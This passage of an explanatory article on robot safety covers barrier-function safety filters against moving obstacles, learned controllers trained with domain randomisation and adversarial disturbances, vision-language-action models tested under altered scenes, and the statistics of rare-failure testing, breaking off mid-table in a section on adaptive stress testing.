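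The new filter shrinks the safe set by an amount that depends on how hard an obstacle can accelerate or turn. Tightening the limit on the current command without changing the safe set helped less than the best versions of the filter. A stricter command limit accounts for the obstacle's possible moves at that moment, but it doesn't keep the robot out of states where no command will be good enough later.

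The guarantee requires the robot to be more agile than the obstacle. In the tests, obstacles could change velocity at up to 0.98 m/s², and the robot could do so at 1.40 m/s² or more. A person walking at 1.4 m/s who stops in half a second decelerates at 2.8 m/s², twice the robot's figure. The proof also requires the robot to keep moving at 1 m/s or more, because the modelled vehicle can't steer when stationary. The proof therefore doesn't cover a cart that stops to let someone pass.

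If engineers don't know how agile the obstacles are, the robot can estimate their agility from their recent motion and add a margin for measurement noise. With these estimates, h became negative in fewer than 17% of trials and the robot collided in fewer than 7%, compared with 93% and 43% for the ordinary filter. But the estimate reflects only what an obstacle has already done, so watching a pedestrian walk straight for ten seconds doesn't show how sharply they can turn. For people, a fixed minimum agility based on measurements of walking seems safer, with the estimate allowed only to raise it.

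Sometimes no command meets two safety conditions, even though each can be met alone. Suppose someone steps in front of the cart and the filter requires at least 1.5 m/s² of braking, but a second barrier condition allows no more than 0.5 m/s² because a forklift is following closely.

When safety conditions conflict, filters often allow a small violation, called slack, and penalise it heavily so that the computer always finds an answer. The guarantee applies only while the slack is zero. Engineers can also rank the conditions, for example by putting people ahead of forklifts, or switch to a backup controller, which a later section covers. To avoid conflicts, they can compute one safe set for all the obstacles, which takes much more computation, or make the robot slower and keep it farther from everything.

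Sah and colleagues compared strict and soft versions of their filter. The strict version ran out of permitted commands more often as the obstacles became more agile. The soft versions always enforced the ordinary condition but only penalised violations of the stronger one. They lack the formal guarantee, but they collided less often than the strict version and had a permitted command almost as often as the ordinary filter. Across 600 paired trials, none of the new versions let h become negative in a trial where the ordinary filter had kept it positive. The robot took longer detours but still reached its goal in more than 99% of trials. For a busy building, the soft version is probably the better choice, provided that the robot logs every violation so engineers can see how often it operates without a guarantee.

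### Tests on real robots

Derajić tested the learned filter on a delivery robot that drove at constant speed among stationary obstacles. Each controller had ten runs with randomly arranged obstacles. All the planners planned 1 second ahead.

| Controller | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with distance limits | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Planner with barrier conditions | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
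| Planner with a learned terminal set | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Planner with distance limits, plus the learned filter | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

The first and last rows use the same planner, so comparing them is the most direct way to see what the filter adds. All eight failures occurred without the filter, which would happen by chance in about one in 2,800 experiments if the filter made no difference. The evidence that the filtered planner beats the best unfiltered one is much weaker. All three failures in that comparison occurred with the unfiltered planner, but this would happen about one time in ten if the two were equally good.

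Ten successes are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below 1% would take 300 runs without a failure. Ten runs can reveal a large improvement and show that the software works on a real robot, but not that the robot is reliable.

In simulations with 100 runs per setting, the planner with the added filter did better than every unfiltered planner that looked up to 2 seconds ahead. When the planners looked 3 seconds ahead, the one with a learned terminal set did equally well. The filter therefore helped most when the planner looked only a short time ahead, as it did in the hardware test, and this helps to explain the result.

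On the real robot, h occasionally fell slightly below zero, possibly because of model error or sensor noise. No collision followed, because the software had enlarged the obstacles and the filter quickly made h positive again. Derajić also flew a small drone with the filter, using four range sensors and a computer on the ground. The drone avoided its obstacles, but the dissertation presents the flight as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

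Derajić and colleagues tested the version for moving obstacles on a simulated wheeled robot among 5, 10 or 15 pedestrians who did not try to avoid it. In 100 scenarios for each crowd size, the filter had the highest success rate. On a real drone facing five other moving drones, it prevented a collision while two older filters did not, but the paper doesn't say how many flights this comparison included.

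The pedestrian model for the wheeled robot assumes that people turn by at most 20 degrees a second and don't change speed. It therefore doesn't cover a person who stops in a doorway, and neither do the assumptions of the planners in the previous section. Derajić and colleagues state that the design alone doesn't prove that the barrier condition holds or that the robot is safe when the model or the perception is wrong.

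Mandaokar and Rinner's filter is for drones that meet fast obstacles. It limits the drone's acceleration towards each obstacle to

(2/H²)·(D − R − cH − m)

where H is how far ahead the filter looks, D is the distance to the obstacle, c is the closing speed, and m is the margin for uncertain positions. R is the distance at which the drone and the obstacle would touch, enlarged for delay, motor limits and the obstacle's own acceleration. For an obstacle that can accelerate at 5 m/s², the last of these adds 10 cm if the filter looks 0.2 s ahead and 40 cm if it looks 0.4 s ahead.

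In 3,000 simulated encounters, the filter succeeded in 99.64% of cases, about the same as three other methods (99.67% to 99.71%). It used 31% to 54% less computing time than they did because it repeatedly corrects the command for the most violated limit instead of solving the full optimisation. In a harder scenario, with noisier detections at long range, the success rate fell to 82.5%. Replacing the filter's early trigger with a simpler one reduced the rate to 34.9%.

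The formula may explain why the trigger matters so much. With H = 0.4 s, R = 0.5 m, c = 3 m/s and m = 15 cm, the simulated drone doesn't have to brake at a distance of 1.85 m, but at 1.37 m it needs its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². It covers those 0.48 m in less than 0.2 s, so a filter that starts slightly late has almost no time left to act.

Mandaokar and Rinner then flew a palm-sized drone 15 times against thrown objects and, in five of those flights, a second drone as well. There were no collisions, but the true success rate could still be as low as 78%. Cameras around the room measured all the positions, so the flights did not test the assumption about perception. An engineer who saw only the success count would probably be too confident, because two of the flights came within 5 mm of contact in the model. The drone and an obstacle touch in the model when their centres are 20 cm apart,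 and the smallest distances in those two flights were 20.1 cm and 20.5 cm.

Small hardware tests would be much more informative if researchers recorded the smallest gap and the smallest h in every run. The most useful tests would also deliberately break the assumptions. Researchers could limit the brakes to 70%, add 0.1 s of delay, shift the reported obstacle positions by 10 cm or use an obstacle that turns twice as fast as the model allows, then repeat each condition a few hundred times at low speed with foam obstacles. The results would show how much error the filter tolerates before the robot hits something, and which margin is worth the lost speed.

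Research is also needed on how to verify that a learned barrier function leaves a permitted command in every state of the safe set, not just the tested ones, and on how robots can check their assumptions in service. The cart could make a short test stop at the start of each shift and use the measured deceleration as a, which would reveal worn brakes before the first delivery. This test would miss a floor mopped an hour later, so the cart would also have to update the value every time it brakes.

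## Training learned controllers for unusual conditions

A safety filter can stop a cart before it reaches a detected wall, but it can't choose footholds on gravel or plan how to grip a torn box. Engineers increasingly train neural networks for these jobs. Such a network, called a learned controller or policy, converts sensor readings directly into motor commands. Its behaviour comes from practice or examples instead of hand-written equations.

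### How robots learn to move

Legged robots and racing drones mostly learn by reinforcement learning in simulation. The network tries commands, a reward r scores the result of each one, and the training software adjusts the network to increase

E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ]

where t counts time steps, γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over all simulated episodes. The reward typically pays for following the commanded speed and deducts for excessive torque. A fall ends the episode, so the robot earns nothing more. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once without breaking anything.

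In 2023 Swift, a University of Zurich drone that learned to race in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But its vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting that a human pilot would hardly notice could make it fail.

Training maximises average reward, so it can favour a controller that fails in rare conditions. Suppose a wider stance would prevent a fall that happens in one episode in 10,000, but would reduce the reward in every episode by 0.1%. Those falls reduce the total reward by at most 0.01%. The wider stance therefore loses at least ten times as much reward as it saves, so even training that works perfectly would favour the narrow stance.

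Robots with arms more often learn by imitation. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the next short stretch of arm motion. To train it, people steer the arm through many tasks, and the model learns to reproduce their movements. Skilled people rarely make serious mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from one.

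Recovering quickly from mistakes can greatly reduce how much of a task a model loses. Suppose a task has T steps and the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. If it never recovers, a mistake ruins half of the task on average, so the expected loss is about εT²/2 steps. If it recovers within r steps, the expected loss is at most about εTr steps. In a 500-step task with an average of one mistake per 10,000 steps, recovering in ten steps reduces the expected loss from 12.5 steps to 0.5.

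### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means varying physics, sensing and scenery during simulated training so the controller doesn't depend on one setting. At the start of each episode, the software draws a new value for each quantity from a range the engineers chose. The ranges below, for a four-legged robot, come from *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025).

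| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Friction | 70% to 130% of normal |
| Motor strength | 90% to 110% of normal |
| Payload | 0 to 5 kg |
| Pushes | Sudden speed changes of up to 1 m/s |
| Delay | 0 to 15 ms |

These ranges cover a worn motor or a heavy load, but not the mopped warehouse floor from the earlier example, which halved the available braking. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that randomisation can help when the real robot falls within or near the variations used in training, but that it guarantees nothing about arbitrary conditions.

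Training can be too hard if the ranges are wide from the start, so engineers often widen them gradually. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) multiplies every range by a coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficient rises by 0.01 whenever the robot finishes an episode without falling and keeps its average speed error below 0.4 m/s, and drops by 0.01 otherwise.

Randomised training makes a controller more cautious, because one set of behaviours has to work across the whole range of conditions. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of randomisation ranges on a humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with tuned ranges, 0.27 m/s with wider ones and 0.35 m/s with narrower ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*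 (2025) reduces the caution by using the desired gait from the simulator to guide the randomised training, and reports more accurate speed control in simulation and on real robots.

What to vary in training matters as much as how widely to vary it. The humanoid in *HuMBLE* (2026) walked well in simulation with stiff ankles, but the real one often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. Adding rough ground to the simulation exposed the controller to many more ankle angles. The researchers added it after the midpoint of the first training phase, so that the robot could first learn its walking style on flat ground. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no clear benefit from randomising actuator gains, which set how strongly the motors correct errors. It makes sense to measure the real motors and delays first, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement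 Learning for Robotics* recommends, and randomise only what remains uncertain.

Even with well-chosen ranges, training rarely includes cases where several bad values coincide. If a robot falls only when six independent quantities are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, random draws produce that combination once in a million episodes. The average reward therefore barely changes even if the robot falls every time the combination occurs.

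### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses a second network, the attacker, to search for combinations of disturbances that make the robot fall. The attacker controls the disturbances and earns a reward when the robot falls. Engineers first train the attacker against a fixed controller, then retrain the controller against the attacker. They may repeat this cycle many times.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that random tests can miss weaknesses that a learned attacker finds. They first tested a simple controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walking on flat ground in simulation. Four kinds of random push caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned attacker with the same limit, 100 newtons in each direction, toppled the robot every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple it with joysticks,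 and only three succeeded.

The timing of the pushes may explain the difference. If a robot falls only when ten pushes in a row each come from the worst of four directions, random pushes topple it about once in a million attempts. A thousand random trials without a fall are therefore weak evidence that the robot can withstand a well-timed sequence.

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, used in DARPA's underground robotics contest. The attacker could change the commanded speed, push the feet with up to 15 newtons, and add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's measured tilt. In simulation, none of these toppled the robot alone, but any two together did. False speed commands combined with tilt errors made the real robot lose its balance when the tilt errors reached 3 degrees, but not when they stayed within 2. Ordinary tilt errors came close to 3 degrees even on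 a flat indoor floor, so errors of that size are realistic, though accidental ones would rarely follow the attacker's timing.

To fix the weakness, the researchers retrained the controller in simulation, using the attacker's disturbances instead of random ones in 5% of encounters. A newly trained attacker then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of 5 degrees. The average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on four types of terrain, so the extra protection had almost no effect on normal walking.

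This protection covers only attacks like those used in training. In another experiment, the first attacker could push the simple controller sideways in only one direction. After retraining, a new attacker that could push in both directions toppled the robot, mostly by pushing in the direction the first attacker could not.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested the approach on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Their attacker receives a small penalty each time it acts, so it learns to save its attacks for vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase. In simulation, a controller trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4% of runs with random disturbances but in none against this attacker. The adversarially trained controller succeeded in 97.4% of runs with random disturbances and 95.7%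 against the attacker. The researchers then ran both controllers on five kinds of terrain, 20 times each.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all terrains, one controller succeeded in 64 of 100 trials (95% interval 54% to 73%) and the other in 90 of 100 (82% to 95%). This is a clear improvement on real hardware, but the better controller still failed on one crossing in ten.

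The penalty for each attack also limited the loss of performance in normal conditions. Constant attacks during training made the controller so cautious that, without disturbances, it performed worse than one trained with domain randomisation alone. With selective attacks, it followed speed commands slightly better than that controller, even without disturbances.

Adversarial training doesn't replace an accurate simulator. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) measured how long a two-legged robot stayed up under disturbance. Modelling its leg linkages correctly raised the average from about 4.8 to 8.5 seconds, and adversarial training added another 1.2 seconds. Adversarial training made a larger difference when commands were noisy. Without it, the success rate fell to 12% at the highest noise level.

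### Adapting to changes during operation

A controller trained under randomised conditions behaves roughly the same way whether the robot carries nothing or 5 kg, while an adaptive controller estimates what has changed and adjusts. In *Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021), one network first learned to walk in simulation with access to normally hidden values such as friction and payload. A second network then learned to estimate a summary of those values from the last half-second of joint movements and commands, which a real robot can measure.

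Other methods learn on the robot itself. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) learns the missing part of a predictive planner's equations of motion as the robot walks, without any earlier training. *PACE* (2026) estimates the disturbance explicitly and compensates for it.

Adaptation suits changes that last, such as a new load or a weakening motor. It reduces normal performance less than wide randomisation does, because the robot doesn't have to be cautious all the time. But adapting takes time. If a 30 kg robot picks up a 5 kg box, a push that used to accelerate it at 1 m/s² now produces 0.86 m/s². If each measurement has a random error of 0.5 m/s², the robot must average about 110 measurements before the change is three times the remaining error. At 50 measurements a second, that takes 2.2 seconds.

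A robot can't detect some changes from its recent history until it is too late to react. If a foot doesn't slip, that shows only that the floor has enough friction for the current step, not how much more is available. When the robot first steps from dry concrete onto ice, its recent history contains only data from the concrete, so it needs either a sensor that detects ice or a gait that was already cautious.

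Researchers often score online learning by its regret, which is how much worse it performs in total than a controller that knew every disturbance in advance. Average regret can shrink towards zero over an hour even if the robot falls in the first second, so low average regret doesn't show that the robot is safe while it learns. A wrong estimate of the disturbance can also make a good controller worse. If the robot mistakes a passing gust for a permanent load, it will lean the wrong way when the gust stops. Engineers usually limit how far and how fast the estimate can move, which also slows adaptation to real changes.

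### Learning from corrections and failures

Corrections provide the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. A typical cycle has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current controller.
2. A person takes over when it starts to go wrong and steers it back.
3. Engineers add the correction to the training data.
4. They retrain the controller and repeat the cycle.

Training on a robot's own attempts covers the mistakes it makes in the places where it works. Physical Intelligence, a US company that develops VLA models, combined these attempts with demonstrations and corrections in a method called RECAP (2025). A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing a task. The training software uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected, which lets the model learn from bad attempts as well as good ones. When the robot is working,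 the model is given the "better" label so that it produces actions of that kind. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and assembling boxes, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Simulation can turn one robot failure into many training scenarios. Google DeepMind uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to suggest why a robot failed, based on video, and to build thousands of simulated variations of real scenes, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Engineers then test possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. If the suggested cause is wrong, however, the simulations may train the robot on the wrong problem.

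Learning from failures gets slower as they become rarer. Suppose each round of training needs 100 failures and halves the failure rate. Starting at 10%, the first round takes 1,000 attempts, the second 2,000 and the third 4,000. Seven rounds reduce the rate to about 0.08% and take 127,000 attempts. At one attempt a minute, 100 robots could finish them in less than a day. This makes 99.9% success a realistic goal for picking boxes. The same method can't reduce collisions with people to one per million hours, because collecting 100 collisions at that rate would take 100 million hours and injure people.

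Retraining can worsen behaviour that was already good. If the new data contains mostly torn boxes, the robot may become slower or clumsier with intact ones. Engineers therefore mix old and new data and repeat the ordinary tests after each round. Robots also need many examples. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes (The Next Web, *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*).

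### Robot arms in changed scenes

LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is a standard test for VLA models. The best models now complete almost all of the tasks, so researchers test them on altered versions. According to *See What Matters* (2026), LIBERO-Plus changes seven aspects of each task, from the camera's viewpoint to the wording of the instruction, and sorts the altered tasks into five levels of difficulty by how many of four reference models complete them. The table gives success rates from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) for OpenVLA and its improved version OpenVLA-OFT, and from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) for a newer model, MCF-Proto.

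| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |

Changes in geometry still cause many failures, though changes in appearance now cause few. Cameras on real robots routinely get bumped, and MCF-Proto fails in three out of ten cases when the viewpoint changes. MCF-Proto describes arm movements relative to a local frame derived from its observations, instead of in fixed coordinates. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* credits this design for the large gains with new viewpoints and starting poses, so not all of the progress comes from more data.

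Controllers that score well on standard tasks can fail much more often when conditions change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0, without further training, failed 3.3% of 2,000 standard runs and 20% of 10,030 altered ones. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that older models' success rates fell from above 90% to zero. Some kept making the same grasping motion after researchers had replaced the target object, which suggests that they had memorised movements instead of learning the task.

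The size of the change matters as well. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested the GR00T-N1.7 model at three levels of severity:

| What changes | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 62% | 66.5% | 61% |
| Camera position | 63% | 46% | 29% |
| Camera shake | 66% | 64% | 31.5% |
| Error in the hand's measured position | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |

Tests should increase each disturbance until the robot fails, then compare that level with the worst expected in service. A team that tested only mild and medium camera shake would wrongly conclude that shake hardly matters, and would be unprepared for its effects on a rough floor.

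A training method that helps one model may not help another. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied one method to two base models and tested each with and without it on the same 1,506 altered tasks. When the cameras were changed, the first model succeeded in 71 tasks only with the method and in 9 only without it. For the second model, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of improvement. Comparing the two versions task by task is far more sensitive than comparing their overall success rates.

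Simulated tests leave out much of the friction and wear that real arms encounter, so RoboArena (2025) compared seven general-purpose policies on real robots at several universities. In more than 600 paired comparisons, evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. Such a test is hard for a developer to tune a model for. But the ranking is only relative, so even the best policy may fail too often for use in a warehouse.

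### The 96% result at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. Apollo 2 humanoids running the model worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They picked loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that the head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said performance fell only slightly after the move to the real line.

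This is a strong result for a humanoid with five-fingered hands in a working factory. By comparison, a wheeled humanoid at a Siemens plant moved containers for more than eight hours, at 60 moves an hour and with a success rate above 90%, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026).

The Mercedes-Benz figure doesn't show what went wrong in the other 4%. A robot that drops a bracket and picks it up again loses a few seconds, but one that gets stuck needs a person's help. An undetected wrong bracket in the container may stop the assembly line later, and a robot that hits a worker could injure someone. Google DeepMind also didn't disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another 凤凰网 article. If the figure means 24 successes in 25 attempts, the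 true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99.9%, but if it means 960 in 1,000, the interval is 95% to 97%.

The meaning of the 96% figure also depends on what counts as one attempt. If it is the rate per bracket and a container needs ten brackets, only 66% of containers would be complete and correct without a retry. At 60 brackets an hour, the robot would make a mistake every 25 minutes on average. Mercedes-Benz would need to know how many of these mistakes the robot notices, because a mistake it notices costs far less than one it misses.

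The figure also does not apply to other jobs. The same model succeeded in all trials with pastry tongs, up from 5% for an earlier model, but in 52% with a brush and dustpan and 40% when folding trousers. Its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, picked up objects from a table in 68% of attempts and from the floor in 46%, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

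### Will more data remove rare failures?

Some researchers expect varied data and practice to remove rare failures, much as these have removed common ones. On LIBERO-Plus, overall success rose from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT and 80% for ABot-M0, which had no training on the altered scenes. Engineers can simulate a rare event as often as they like, and robots in a fleet can share what one of them learns. A learner also doesn't need to encounter every combination of conditions. The earlier example has 9.8 million combinations but only 50 separate levels, and learning those 50 may be enough if their effects are largely independent.

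On this view, hard limits also have weaknesses. A safety filter can't protect the robot from a glass door that the robot's sensors miss, and better detection comes from more data. Nobody has written equations that cover every way a robot could spill coffee or crush a box. Safety margins also slow the robot down, as in the earlier example where four modest errors quadrupled the braking distance.

Others argue that no data set can cover every rare failure, so learned control needs hard limits around it. Suppose the kth most common kind of failure has a frequency proportional to 1/k². After N hours, the robot has typically encountered the kinds that occur more than once in that time, which are roughly the √N most common. The remaining kinds make up about 1/√N of all failures. Even if one example were always enough to fix a kind of failure, reducing the remaining failures tenfold would take a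 hundred times as much data.

Conditions also interact. Shi and colleagues' controller withstood each kind of attack alone but failed under any two combined, so learning 50 separate levels may not be enough. Even if training removed the last dangerous failure, engineers would struggle to confirm it, because they must restart the count of failure-free hours whenever they retrain the network. A filter can stay the same through every retraining, so engineers can keep adding to the evidence about it. Its proof also covers every state in its model, including rare ones.

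The two positions conflict less when robots have separate targets for being helpful and for avoiding harm. Dropped boxes and calls for help are frequent and minor enough to learn from, and training on more data has reduced them so far. Robots can't practise on real collisions with people, but a limit on speed, distance or force applies even in situations missing from the training data. Google DeepMind itself doesn't rely on training alone. Its Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a mechanism that adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid hazards. 凤凰网 reports that this mechanism raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. This is evidence that run-time corrections can make even a well-trained model safer, though it doesn't show that the mechanism guarantees safety.

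### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would measure how failures fall with added data in conditions that the training left out. Researchers could fit

F(N) = c·N^(−b) + F∞

where F is the failure rate, N is the amount of training data, and c sets the scale. The exponent b shows how quickly data helps, and F∞ is the failure rate that no amount of similar data removes. If F∞ is zero, the exponent determines the price of a hundredfold improvement:

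| b | Increase in data needed for 100 times fewer failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 10,000 times |
| 0.25 | 100 million times |

For a fair test, researchers would have to exclude whole kinds of condition from training, such as all wet floors or all moved cameras, not just some examples of each. They would train the same model on three amounts of data, each ten times the last, and run 1,000 trials with each version. If the smallest data set gives 100 failures, b is 0.5 and F∞ is zero, the larger ones should give about 32 and 10. If F∞ is 3% instead, the count for the largest data set should stay above 30, well outside the 95% interval of 5 to 18 for a count of ten.

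At five minutes a trial, this would take 250 robot-hours per condition. According to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026), RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face, plans to offer 10,000 hours on more than 100 real robots in 140 environments and to publish every attempt, including failures. That would be enough to test 40 conditions. It wouldn't reveal failures that happen once in a million hours, so applying the curve to those would mean extrapolating far beyond the data.

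A second measurement would show whether hard limits are still needed. Researchers could run each version of the controller with a safety filter in unfamiliar conditions, log every command the filter changes, and replay those moments in simulation without the filter. If collisions in the replays fall towards zero as the training data grows, even in combinations of conditions absent from training, the filter is becoming only a precaution. If collisions level off above zero, the robot still depends on the filter, and engineers should improve the robot's sensors and brakes before collecting more demonstrations.

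## Searching for rare failures before deployment

A robot's makers need to find out how the finished system fails before it enters service, but ordinary tests seldom reveal this. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, 10,000 random simulated runs have a 99% chance of not including it. Engineers therefore make dangerous conditions more common in tests than in service. To estimate how often the robot would fail in service, they correct for the added danger in the tests.

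A disturbance here means anything outside the control software that affects a run, such as a gust, a measurement error or a person who changes direction. Call all the disturbances in one run x, and their probability in service p(x). Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three aims:

| Aim | What the engineer obtains | Main use |
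|---|---|---|
| Find any failure (falsification) | Any x that makes the robot fail | Finding faults to fix |
| Find the likeliest failure | The failing x with the highest p(x) | Deciding what to fix first |
| Estimate the failure probability | The total probability of every failing x | Checking a target |

Three of the same researchers co-wrote a textbook on the subject, *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues), which covers these searches before formal proofs and runtime monitoring.

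The warehouse cart shows how the answers differ. Suppose it drives at 2 m/s with a 2 m detection zone. Its deceleration averages 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2, its reaction time averages 0.3 s with a standard deviation of 0.05, and both are normally distributed. Weak brakes alone cause a collision if deceleration falls to 1.43 m/s², and a slow reaction alone causes one if the reaction time reaches 0.5 s. The most likely failure combines a deceleration of 1.58 m/s² with a reaction time of 0.37 s. It is about 2.7 times as likely as the failure from weak brakes alone and 130 times as likely as the one from a slow reaction alone. The total probability of a collision is about 0.7% each time an obstacle appears at the edge of the zone.

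### Scenario lists and fault injection

Engineers can start with situations they expect to be dangerous. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger) describes how a start-up did this for a disinfection robot, which shines ultraviolet light on surfaces and must switch off its lamps when people come near. The engineers listed the ways each component could fail, estimated each failure's severity, likelihood and chance of being detected, and used the estimates to decide what to test first.

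Fault injection means adding a fault on purpose. An engineer runs a scene normally, then repeats it with one change, such as a frozen camera image or a delayed command. The timing matters as much as the type of fault. If a cart's camera freezes for half a second in an empty aisle, nothing happens, but if it freezes at a blind corner, the cart travels 1 m using an old image.

Single faults are few enough to test every one. With the sensor-fault software described earlier, this takes 376 runs per scene. Testing every pair takes 69,936 runs, or about seven weeks on one computer if each run takes a minute.

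A related technique, fuzzing, feeds software unexpected or badly timed inputs. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used it on small drones and found, among other faults, that they inconsistently handled commands to change flight mode.

A team can easily repeat a list of tests after every software update, and a failed test usually points to the cause of the failure. However, the list includes only the tests that someone thought of.

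### Letting an algorithm look for failures

A falsification algorithm can find combinations that nobody would list. Engineers first need a number that falls as the robot gets closer to failing, such as the smallest gap between the robot and any obstacle during a run. A typical search then works like this:

1. Simulate a batch of disturbances.
2. Keep those that produced the smallest gaps.
3. Change or combine them slightly and simulate again.
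4. Stop when the robot fails or the computing budget runs out.

A search for failures can get stuck at a near miss if every small change to the test conditions makes the robot safer, even though a collision exists elsewhere. Corso and colleagues therefore favour algorithms that keep exploring other parts of the space of test conditions. They also describe measures of coverage, such as the size of the largest region without a test. An engineer can stop when more runs barely increase coverage, but this is weak evidence of safety if a small untested region could contain a failure.

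Slow simulators limit how many disturbances a search can try. In the UAV Testing Competition, programs place boxes in the path of a simulated drone that runs PX4's obstacle-avoidance software. The goal is to make the drone pass within 1.5 m of a box, but a single simulation can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025).

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, trained a small neural network on the results of 2,716 random tests to predict how close the drone would come to a box without running the simulator. They used it to screen large batches of random tests, then simulated only a varied selection of those it predicted to be most dangerous. On average, 42% of the selected tests brought the drone within 1.5 m of a box, compared with about 10% of random tests. Finding one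 dangerous test therefore took about 2.4 simulations instead of 10. At that rate, the method needs fewer simulations than random testing, even counting the 2,716 used for training, once it has found about 360 dangerous tests.

To use the network on a new route, the researchers rotate and shift part of that route to match the route in the training data. The predictions transferred less well between routes with different flight-path characteristics, probably because a drone coming out of a sharp turn approaches the same boxes with a different speed and heading. A wrong prediction can waste a simulation or cause a dangerous test to be missed, but it can't create a false failure, because the full simulator checks every selected test.

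Failures also depend on the starting conditions. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driverless cars, first trains an opposing driver to cause failures. It then searches for other starting positions, lanes and speeds that make the failing scenes worse or reveal new failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification search may return a collision that happens only in very unlikely conditions, such as a hurricane. Adaptive stress testing looks for more likely failures by giving the search a higher reward when it chooses plausible disturbances. An early use, recounted in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), looked for the most likely mid-air collisions in a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

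As in adversarial training, a neural network chooses a disturbance at each time step. Here the network's reward has three parts:

- At each step, it receives log p(a), where a is the disturbance it chose. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost more.
- If the run ends without a failure, it pays a large penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between the robot and the obstacle.
- If the robot fails, it pays no penalty.

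The logarithm turns the product of many small probabilities into a sum, so the network can learn from each step.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive stress testing on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scene, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At 50 m, the noise along the road had a standard deviation of 2 m. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generator on the least safe 30% of its own samples.

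| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
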